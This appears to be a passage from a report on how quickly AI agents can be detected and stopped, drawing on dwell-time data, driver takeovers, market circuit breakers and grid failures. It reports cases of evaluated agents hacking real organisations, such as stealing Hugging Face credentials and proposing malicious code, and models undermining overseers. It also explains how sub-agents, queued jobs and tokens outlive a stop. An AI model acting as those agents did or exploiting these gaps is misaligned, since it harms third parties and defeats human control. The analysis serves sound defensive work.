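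Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incident, in April, therefore went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, depending on its exact date. Nearly all of that time passed before the review began.

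Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An automatic check that caught all six and wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms, so only 4 percent of its alarms would have been real. That would be a serious problem if each alarm halted a test, but in a review after the fact, a small team can read about 147 transcripts in a day or two. A company that can't act on every alarm immediately can still check its records every night, and a nightly check would have cut the delay from three months to about a day.

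These are the delays in the cases with dates on both ends:

| Case | First action | Discovery | Attribution | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on its own package server | 26 June | 27 June, by an alert | Soon after the alert | Under 28 hours, but nobody stopped the run |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, discovered by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | At most 58 hours |
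| The same attack, discovered by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July, by an alert about a different attack | 20 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | April | 24 July | 24 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |

### How long human intruders stay hidden

Security companies have long measured the same interval for human attackers as dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's entry to its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days.

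Organisations that found an intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those that heard of it from outsiders took a median of 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Hugging Face was much faster than either group. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for nearly as long as a typical spy does, even though spies work hard to stay hidden and Anthropic could at any time read the full records of the tests in which the AI models were running.

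Time to harm has meanwhile been shrinking. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which steals the data or locks the victim's files. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. He advises treating routine malware alerts as signs of a larger attack to come. The alert of 27 June at OpenAI would have been worth treating this way. However, acting on every minor alert means people have to handle many more false alarms, so it is feasible only if the response takes little effort and causes little disruption, such as withdrawing an agent's network access for an hour.

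Long delays also destroy evidence. Kutscher mentions intruders who used a tool called BRICKSTORM to stay hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. Those organisations may find an intruder but never learn how it got in. If Anthropic had kept its records for only 90 days, anything from before 25 April would have been gone when it searched them on 24 July.

### The cases that nobody has found

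All these figures cover only incidents that somebody discovered. Mandiant's median leaves out intrusions that are still undetected, and the AI cases leave out much more because they are so recent. As of October 2026, any known incident that began in June was detected within about four months. Suppose ten incidents begin in the same month, and five are discovered within a week and the other five after a year. Someone who counts them after six months will find only the first five and conclude that discovery takes less than a week.

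The cases also came to light in a cluster. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, too, reported in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing of these disclosures reflects when companies started to look, and is little evidence of when such incidents became common.

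Public cases are also biased in the other direction, because they overrepresent failures of monitoring. A company has little reason to announce that a filter halted an agent within a second of its first forbidden request. The delays above are probably longer than is typical for closely supervised agents and shorter than is typical for agents that nobody is watching. When harm is spread thinly across many members of the public, there may be no log to search.

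## Diagnosis and decision by people

When an alarm goes off, somebody has to notice it, diagnose the problem, weigh the consequences of stopping unnecessarily and get the authority to stop. The process can end early at any of these steps. At OpenAI, the response to the 27 June alert ended at the decision about whether to stop, although responders had already traced the alert to its source.

### How quickly people respond

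Some of the best measurements of people taking over from machines come from cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and signal the driver to take over when they can't handle a situation. The takeover time runs from this signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers have an easier job than people responding to an AI incident, because the alarm concerns the car they are sitting in and they don't need permission to act.

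Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. According to Claims Journal (2017), they put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to allow for the whole range of times, not only the average.

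People respond faster when the situation is urgent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over control from automated vehicles. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers are quicker than the average and a few are much slower, so a car that allows only the average time will give some drivers too little.

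*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter take-over times when the request came as a sound or vibration, when drivers were not holding a device, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied more when the average was longer, so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

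Some cars give far less warning than people need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that alerted the driver to take over about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond can't keep the car in its lane, even though the alarm was correct.

Taking the wheel is also just the first step in a driver's response. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Similarly, an engineer can acknowledge an alert within seconds and still need an hour to understand it.

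According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), the most promising models of takeovers assume that drivers accumulate evidence until they have enough to act. This resembles the running score that a monitor keeps. If an alert contains only "unusual network activity", the responder has to collect the rest of the evidence by hand while the agent keeps working. An alert that includes the agent's task, its credentials and its last fifty actions gives the responder some of that evidence immediately.

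### Watching a system that rarely fails

Eriksson and Stanton's drivers knew that another request would come within 45 seconds, whereas an operator supervising a reliable system may wait months for a real emergency. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this makes people worse at the job. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask them to watch for the moments when the automation fails. Bainbridge drew on research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators' skills also fade with disuse, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need those skills most.

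More recent evidence also fits Bainbridge's argument. Perez cites exercises by Benton and colleagues (2024) in which AI models undermined the people overseeing them. The models succeeded partly because the evaluators had grown inattentive and trusting. The finding that drivers respond faster after one earlier takeover suggests that a little recent practice helps.

Using a program to monitor removes the problem of attention, but its alarms still go to people who have seldom handled a real incident. Sending them more alarms would mostly train them to dismiss alarms. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm, and that takeovers get worse when drivers have much more time than they need. Drills are better practice. An operator can stage an incident with a harmful agent in a test environment and measure how long the staff take to order a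 stop.

### The cost of a needless stop

Responders often hesitate because they don't want to halt useful work over a false alarm. Suppose that the alarm has a probability p of being real, that a real incident does h of damage per minute, and that halting the system costs c per minute in lost work. If the responders spend d minutes investigating while the system runs, the expected damage is p × h × d. If they halt it first and then investigate, they lose c × d, but this loss is needless only when the alarm is false, so its expected value is (1 − p) × c × d. The length of the investigation cancels out, and halting first is better whenever

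p × h > (1 − p) × c

If one alarm in 25 is real, as in the imagined check on Anthropic's transcripts, p is 0.04, and halting first is better whenever a real incident does more than 24 times as much damage per minute as the halt costs. If halting a test run wastes $100 of computing time a minute, the damage would have to exceed $2,400 a minute. Knight Capital lost about $10.2 million a minute. Even if a halt had cost it $100,000 a minute in legitimate business, halting first would have been right with a 1% chance that the alarm was real.

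The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily and that operators can pause and resume the system with little disruption. If restarting is disruptive, a short investigation may be worth doing before pausing. The formula also fails if halting is dangerous, as it can be for a moving vehicle.

The person deciding may not face these consequences, however. An engineer who halts an important run needlessly has to explain it to colleagues that afternoon, while the damage from letting it continue may fall on strangers later. In June, OpenAI would have lost some research time from a needless halt, while most of the harm that followed in July fell on Hugging Face.

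Pilots face a similar choice when they land. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when close to the ground. The crew should then go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. Only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around, according to a 2017 study by Blajev and Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation, which Perez cites. Pilots have the means, training and authority to go around. They probably continue because most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so they learn from experience to see going around as unnecessary. Airlines have responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

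The riders who passed the man caught in the Boston escalator needed no permission to stop it either. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. The two events may have differed in other ways, but this one comparison suggests that people can learn to decide much faster with the same button.

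Making a stop button easy to find can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority long kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

### Who may give the order

The person who sees the danger often lacks the authority to stop the system. In most US workplaces, an employee who notices a serious hazard has the right to refuse the work but not to shut down the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An AI company can similarly decide in advance which on-call engineer may halt a run without consulting anyone.

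The system also has to check that an order comes from someone authorized to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Checking identities slows a stop a little, so operators need to set up the checks before an emergency.

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database gives some idea of how often authority is the obstacle. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the rest independently, using the same fixed instructions. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the others, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had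 registered in advance.

The study did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study classed this as an incident without a stop.

Of the 241 stops in the study, only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. The others came from companies withdrawing their products, agencies and courts issuing orders, or providers cutting off service.

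Perez also sorted incidents by how autonomous the system was. He counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The breakdown below comes from his published figures, with the numbers for unused stops calculated by subtraction.

| Outcome | Non-agentic systems | Systems assisting a human decision | Agentic systems |
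|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Not stopped, although a stop was available | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Not stopped, because nobody had the authority | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Not stopped, because the technical means did not exist | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents in which the system was not stopped, or 57 percent, somebody could have stopped it and did not. In the other 35, no stop was available, and 30 of those lacked the technical means. Perez's finding that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop therefore holds only for these 35 cases. People's failure to decide was a more common obstacle than missing equipment, even for the most autonomous systems.

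The missing element also varied with the type of harm. Among incidents with no available stop, it was legal or institutional in 92 percent of cases of economic harm, 90 percent of societal harm and 83 percent of informational harm, but only 20 percent of physical harm. The physical category includes harm involving chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, which accounted for 18 of its 51 cases without the technical means.

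These numbers depend on difficult judgments. In 80 percent of the incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60 percent. The chance-corrected score for the second question was 0.32, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also chose 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, checked them, and changed the classification of five. He treated deepfakes and similar content as legal failures by convention, which raises the legal share for every harm except physical harm.

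Hindsight may inflate the count of unused stops. The models were given reports of past harm, so they may have counted a stop as available when nobody at the time knew it was needed. Some of the 47 agentic cases may therefore be failures of detection rather than decision.

### Pausing by default

Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This applies to its most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, which now page staff at any hour. Responders may end the experiment immediately. OpenAI is also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers the page.

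Previously, the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Under the new rule, engineers pause the run if they are in doubt, which limits the time spent on diagnosis and decision. The rule also protects an engineer who halts a run after half an hour of uncertainty, who is following an instruction and doesn't have to defend a personal judgment. The drawbacks are that some harmless experiments will stop, and that an engineer under pressure to keep one running may be too quick to call an alarm false.

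The harm an agent can do in the half hour depends on its speed. During the July attack, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds. That allows 30 × 60 / 5 = 360 rounds of commands in 30 minutes on each machine. The agents ran code on 41 machines, so if the program had been active on all of them, the total would have been 14,760 rounds. These are upper limits, because many rounds may have fetched no new command.

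| Activity | Pace | In 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, average of the reconstructed actions | 160 an hour | 80 |
| The same attack on 11 July | 320 an hour | 160 |
| Fetching commands on one compromised machine | One every 5 seconds | 360 |
| The file deletion attributed to Claude Code | 466 files a second | About 840,000 |

OpenAI's monitoring system is also meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If a severe alert took that long to reach the responders, they would not have to pause until the numbers in the table had doubled.

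In the theft from Hugging Face, an agent uploaded a file at 04:35 on 11 July that would trick the company's servers into revealing their secrets. By 05:04, working credentials were on the agents' message board. If responders had been paged at the time of the upload and taken their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the agents at 05:05, too late to prevent the theft. But the pause would have come eleven hours before the most damaging part of the attack, when the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. It would have had to cover all the runs, because agents in other evaluations picked up the stolen credentials.

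It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. That alert came from a network monitoring tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as applying to the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The alert was also accurate, since the agents were scanning the network. If responders may dismiss an accurate alert as a false alarm because such behaviour is expected in a hacking test, the rule changes little. OpenAI says it is defining which behaviours require escalation and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which could settle the question.

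Representative Casar (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the company had allowed evaluations to continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. In July, however, OpenAI did interrupt its cyber evaluations for repairs, so a rule about pausing would not have helped. The mistake was the decision to restart. A quick pause only postpones the problem if responders restart without understanding the cause.

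According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This would remove the half hour, but the monitor would have to be accurate enough to act without anybody checking it.

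## Stops that trigger without a person

A household circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current in a wire passes a set threshold. The halt is latching, meaning the power stays off until someone resets the switch, even though the current has dropped to zero. An automatic stop for an AI agent can work the same way. The harness counts something, such as emails sent or money spent, halts the agent at a preset number and keeps it halted until a person restarts it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have been such a stop if the company had connected it to its orders.

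Because people investigate only after the halt, diagnosis and decision drop out of the time to stop:

time to stop = detection latency + actuation

An automatic limit can let through far fewer actions if it latches, meaning it stays tripped until a person resets it. Suppose a harness lets an agent send 50 emails a minute. If the limit resets itself every minute, a faulty agent can send 3,000 emails an hour. If the limit latches, the agent can send only 50 before it has to wait for a person to check it. However, the system may stay idle for a long time after a false alarm.

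People still make a decision, but they make it when they choose the threshold, before they know the circumstances in which it will trigger.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-documented success of an automatic stop occurred during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), concentrates on the E-mini. This futures contract tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

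At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other firms' computers began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. By 2:45, the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

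With so few buyers, stop orders became dangerous. Investors use a stop order to limit their losses by selling once the price falls to a given level. Each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, Duffy (2010) told a Senate subcommittee how this happened at CME, which he chaired. Ordinary sales took the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. A stop order for 150 contracts took it to 1,060.25 and triggered others, which took it to 1,059. There, another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, and more stop orders would have followed.

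CME's trading system has a function called Stop Logic that checks how far a chain of stop orders would move the price. The threshold for the E-mini was 6 points, about half a percent, and the fall from 1,062 to 1,056 reached it. At 2:45:28, the system stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. At that pace, it would have fallen another 38 points, or 3.6 percent, in the 1.5 seconds an average driver takes to react.

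During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. Trading then restarted automatically through the same auction that opens each trading day, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Nobody decided on the stop or the restart. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The pause interrupted the chain of stop orders, since no order could execute for five seconds, but it is harder to show that it caused the recovery. The regulators' staff write that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. They conclude that a pause can be an effective way to give traders time to reassess. CME Group (2010), which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, goes further and claims that the pause let traders supply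 the orders that ultimately led to the rally.

Buyers might have returned without the pause because prices were low, and nobody can rerun the afternoon to check. But the recovery didn't depend on the fund giving up selling. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. This fits the view that the main problem was a momentary shortage of buyers, which a short pause can relieve.

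Duffy also compares the E-mini with individual shares, which kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini's pause. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but Duffy believes that orders moved to other exchanges. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so one pause covered all of it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the pause, because the shares were also losing buyers for a different reason.

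### Many systems stopping at once

Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had automatic pauses of their own. When prices fell sharply, many of their systems halted so that staff could assess whether the prices were errors, how much the firm could lose and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms then withdrew from the market completely. Others traded by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

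Each pause protected the firm that used it and lasted until a person decided to restart, but together the pauses removed the buyers from the market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, after people had checked their data and resumed trading.

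Automatic disconnections also played a part in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Generating plants disconnect automatically to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high. But plants can also help to hold the voltage down, so when one disconnects, the voltage may rise for the rest. The final expert report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traces the blackout to several factors that led to fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections. According to Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all electricity consumption in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring the supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

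Oscillations and poor voltage control preceded the protective disconnections, which spread the fault but did not start it. Without the disconnections, the high voltage might have damaged equipment and made restoration much slower. Some triggers may still have been too sensitive. Small solar installations reacted to high voltage even while the transmission grid was within acceptable limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*.

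A different automatic defence did start as designed, but it addressed the wrong problem. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the Spanish and Portuguese grids automatically disconnected customers, which could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, and it tends to raise the voltage.

AI agents that share work could fail in the same way. For example, ten agents might each handle 80 requests an hour, with an automatic stop for any agent that exceeds 100. If one halts and the others take over its work, each handles about 89. If two halt, each remaining agent handles 100. When a third halts, the remaining seven would have to handle about 114 each, so they all stop. The operator can prevent this by making the agents refuse the extra requests, but some customers would then go unanswered.

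### 1,278 halts in one morning

After 2010, US regulators and exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual securities. By 2015, trading in a security stopped for five minutes if its price stayed for 15 seconds at the edge of a permitted band around its recent average.

The pauses faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy selling in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its basket, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can do this only if they can trade both and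 know what both are worth.

*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, found that by 9:35 that morning, five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the S&P 500. Automatic halts then stopped trading in many exchange-traded funds as well. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, count 773 halts triggered by rising prices and 505 by falling ones, so 60 percent of the halts interrupted a rise, at a time when many prices were recovering from their lows. Novick and colleagues work for BlackRock, which sells such funds, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, draws the same conclusion from the SEC's data.

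The halts hampered pricing, but they probably did not start the disorder. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds halted because trading surged and too few traders were willing to take the other side. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products did not halt.

Restarting trading was a weak point. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports a complaint that five minutes was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds and thinly traded shares halted again almost immediately. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, noted that exchanges had no common rules for reopening. In January 2017 the SEC approved a modified reopening process (Federal Register, 2017). A committee advising the regulators had thought that the five-second pause of 2010 worked well but might also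 be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### A thousand false stops a day

Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. An automatic stop catches all ten and wrongly halts an agent on only 0.1 percent of harmless actions. That sounds accurate, but 0.1 percent of 999,990 is about 1,000. The company gets 1,010 halts a day, one every 86 seconds, and only ten of them are justified:

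share of halts that are justified = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If a person needs five minutes to check and restart each agent, handling the halts takes 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. The table shows how much accuracy the company would need.

| False alarms among harmless actions | False stops a day | Justified share | Checking time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours |
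| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 1.7 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% | 55 minutes |

Even a thousand false stops are worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 100 times as much damage as a needless halt. That ratio is easy to reach if a halt delays one agent by five minutes and the harm is a deleted database, but much harder if every halt shuts down the whole service. An automatic stop should therefore halt as little as possible, ideally only the suspicious action.

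Requiring two triggers to agree would also reduce false alarms. If each had a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate and they erred independently, both would flag one harmless action in a million, or one a day in a system that takes a million actions a day. But if each caught only 90 percent of harmful actions, together they would catch 81 percent. Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but innocent action may well set off both.

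Current monitors miss many harmful actions too. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. At a detection rate of 50 percent, the company in the example would still have a thousand false stops a day but miss five of its ten harmful actions. OpenAI's goal of fully autonomous shutdown covers only severe issues, which should reduce false stops.

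Bad data can also cause false stops. The exchanges that ran the US trading pauses found that most pauses affected securities that were not trading at or near the time, according to Justia (2016). They blamed the reference price, which was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell when a share did not trade at the opening. If a share is worth $20 but the only offers are to buy at $19 and to sell at $41, the midpoint is $30, and an ordinary trade at $20 looks like a fall of a third. The SEC then approved using the previous day's closing price instead, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment*.

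### Slow drift, stale data and deliberate triggers

On 6 May 2010 the E-mini fell by about 3 percent in the four minutes before the final plunge. This fall of more than 30 points was five times Stop Logic's threshold but did not trigger it, because Stop Logic responded only to chains of stop orders. The pauses that regulators later introduced for individual shares could also miss large falls. They triggered when a price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, so a share that lost 9 percent every five minutes would never have set them off, though it would have lost 43 percent of its value in half an hour.

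A threshold measured from a fixed starting point catches slow drift, but usually late. The US market-wide halts worked this way. They did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow Jones index had fallen slightly less than 10 percent, and the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent. An operator can combine this type of threshold with one measured over a short window, for example by limiting an agent's spending per minute and per month.

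On 24 August 2015, stale data kept the market-wide halt from triggering. By then the threshold was a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 percent, but the published index fell only 5.2 percent because it still used the previous Friday's closing prices for the many shares that had not yet started trading in New York. An agent's spending limit could fail in the same way if it relied on an account balance updated only once a night.

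An attacker can also trigger a stop on purpose. On a website that locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out. An AI agent that reads incoming email has a similar weakness if suspicious text is enough to halt it. If a person needs five minutes to restart the agent, an attacker can keep it halted indefinitely by sending one email every five minutes. The operator may then raise the threshold for halting so that the agent can work, and the attacker can follow with a real attack.

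An automatic stop is safer if it triggers on what the agent tries to do, because outsiders control what the agent reads, such as email. It is also safer to halt only the task that the email concerns. Neither measure is enough for an agent that guards a network, because an intruder benefits when that agent halts. Such an agent needs a replacement that takes over when it stops, or a network that refuses new connections until someone restarts the agent.

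## Carrying out the stop across a distributed system

Once a person or an automatic trigger has ordered a stop, the only remaining step is to carry it out. This takes seconds if the agent is a single program on one computer. Larger systems run on many computers, often belonging to several companies, and Axios notes that they have no single plug to pull. An operator has to halt several parts separately, and some keep acting after the others have stopped.

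### What keeps running

Suppose a company uses an agent to correct customer records, and an engineer presses "stop" on its dashboard. The order first reaches the agent's process, the running program that contains the harness. Kubernetes, a popular system for running programs across groups of computers, signals a program to finish and by default waits 30 seconds before ending it by force, so the agent may keep working in the meantime. Killing the process by hand can be worse, because Kubernetes usually treats this as a crash and starts a replacement. To prevent this, the engineer has to set the number of copies to zero.

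Halting one process does not stop the agents it has started on other machines. Operators can halt these one by one only if they work faster than new agents appear. Perez puts the number of OpenAI agents in the July test at about 1,200. At one a second, an operator would need 20 minutes to halt that many. If each agent started another every ten minutes on average, 1,200 agents would start two new ones a second, and the total would grow while the operator worked. The operator therefore has to block the creation of new agents before halting the existing ones.

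An agent may also have left jobs in a queue, where other programs pick them up when they are free. Those programs may need neither the agent nor the model. Amazon's queue service keeps an unread job for four days by default, but scheduled jobs can wait much longer. A script the agent set to run on the first of each month will run next month too unless somebody finds and disables it.

The operator can't control requests that the agent has already sent. A database may finish a long command after the program that sent it has stopped. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, and they stopped all related evaluations. But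 halting an agent doesn't withdraw a proposed change, which the project's maintainers can still accept.

Copies on other people's machines are the hardest to reach. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't halt the copies. Even a government order to shut down a data centre may achieve little, because a distributed application may continue running elsewhere, as A-Team Insight points out. If OpenAI had halted every agent during the July attack, the program the agents had installed on Hugging Face's machines would presumably have kept checking for commands until Hugging Face removed it.

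### Why a token can outlast its agent

The access tokens that agents present to other services expire after a set time. Many are self-contained, meaning that the receiving service checks a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the system that issued it. If the issuer cancels such a token, the service will still accept it until it expires.

The large cloud providers document roughly similar lifetimes. Administrators can change many of these settings.

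| Provider | Default lifetime | How soon a withdrawal of access takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Entra ID) | 60 to 90 minutes | Up to about 15 minutes at services that support early withdrawal, otherwise when the token expires |
| Google Cloud | 1 hour | Usually about 2 minutes for a change of permissions, sometimes 7 or more |
| Amazon Web Services | 1 hour for a temporary role, adjustable from 15 minutes to 12 hours | Soon after an administrator blocks older sessions, but with no guaranteed time |

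In the following invented timeline, the agent passes its token to a sub-agent on another machine. The database accepts any valid token, and the sub-agent wrongly changes 20 records a minute.

| Time | Event | Dashboard | Can records still change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:52 | The agent obtains a token valid for an hour and starts the sub-agent | Running | Yes |
| 14:00 | The engineer orders a stop | Running | Yes |
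| 14:00:05 | The agent's process ends | Stopped | Yes, through the sub-agent |
| 14:10 | The engineer disables the agent's account, so it can't obtain new tokens | Stopped | Yes, with the existing token |
| 14:52 | The token expires | Stopped | No |

The dashboard is accurate about the process it monitors, but the sub-agent works for another 52 minutes after the stop order and alters about 1,040 records. An incident report based on the dashboard would give an actuation time of five seconds.

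If the database had looked up the agent's permissions on every request, removing them at 14:00 would have taken effect in two to seven minutes, at Google's usual speed, and the sub-agent would have altered only 40 to 140 records.

Shorter tokens also help. If an agent renews an hour-long token each time it expires, the token has half an hour left on average when a stop comes at a random moment. With 15-minute tokens, the average is seven and a half minutes and the maximum is 15, which limits the damage in the example to 300 records. But agents then depend more heavily on the identity service. If it fails for 15 minutes, every agent loses access, including those doing useful work. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes a security executive, Jim Sherlock, who recommends such time-limited credentials as a "ticking clock".

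Token expiry stops an agent only if the agent can't renew its access. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which the holder can exchange for new access tokens. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, so a sub-agent with one could continue for months if nobody revoked the token. Many ordinary API keys never expire.

### Where to apply the halt

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers agents like these in its interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, which dates the post to 20 August 2026, the NCSC advises organisations to ensure that they can halt an agent's activity immediately. When necessary, this goes beyond ending a process and includes restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model infrastructure, the computers that run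 the model.

An operator can apply a halt in four places, which differ in speed and in what they leave running. The times below are rough.

| Halt applied to | Speed | What may keep acting | What else it may disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process | Seconds, or about 30 if the software lets it finish | Sub-agents elsewhere, queued jobs, anything holding its tokens | Little beyond the agent's own task |
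| Credentials | Minutes, or up to an hour or more if services only check expiry | Anything using other credentials | Every program that shares the account |
| The network | Seconds to minutes | Work inside the machine, jobs already sent elsewhere | Other programs on the same network |
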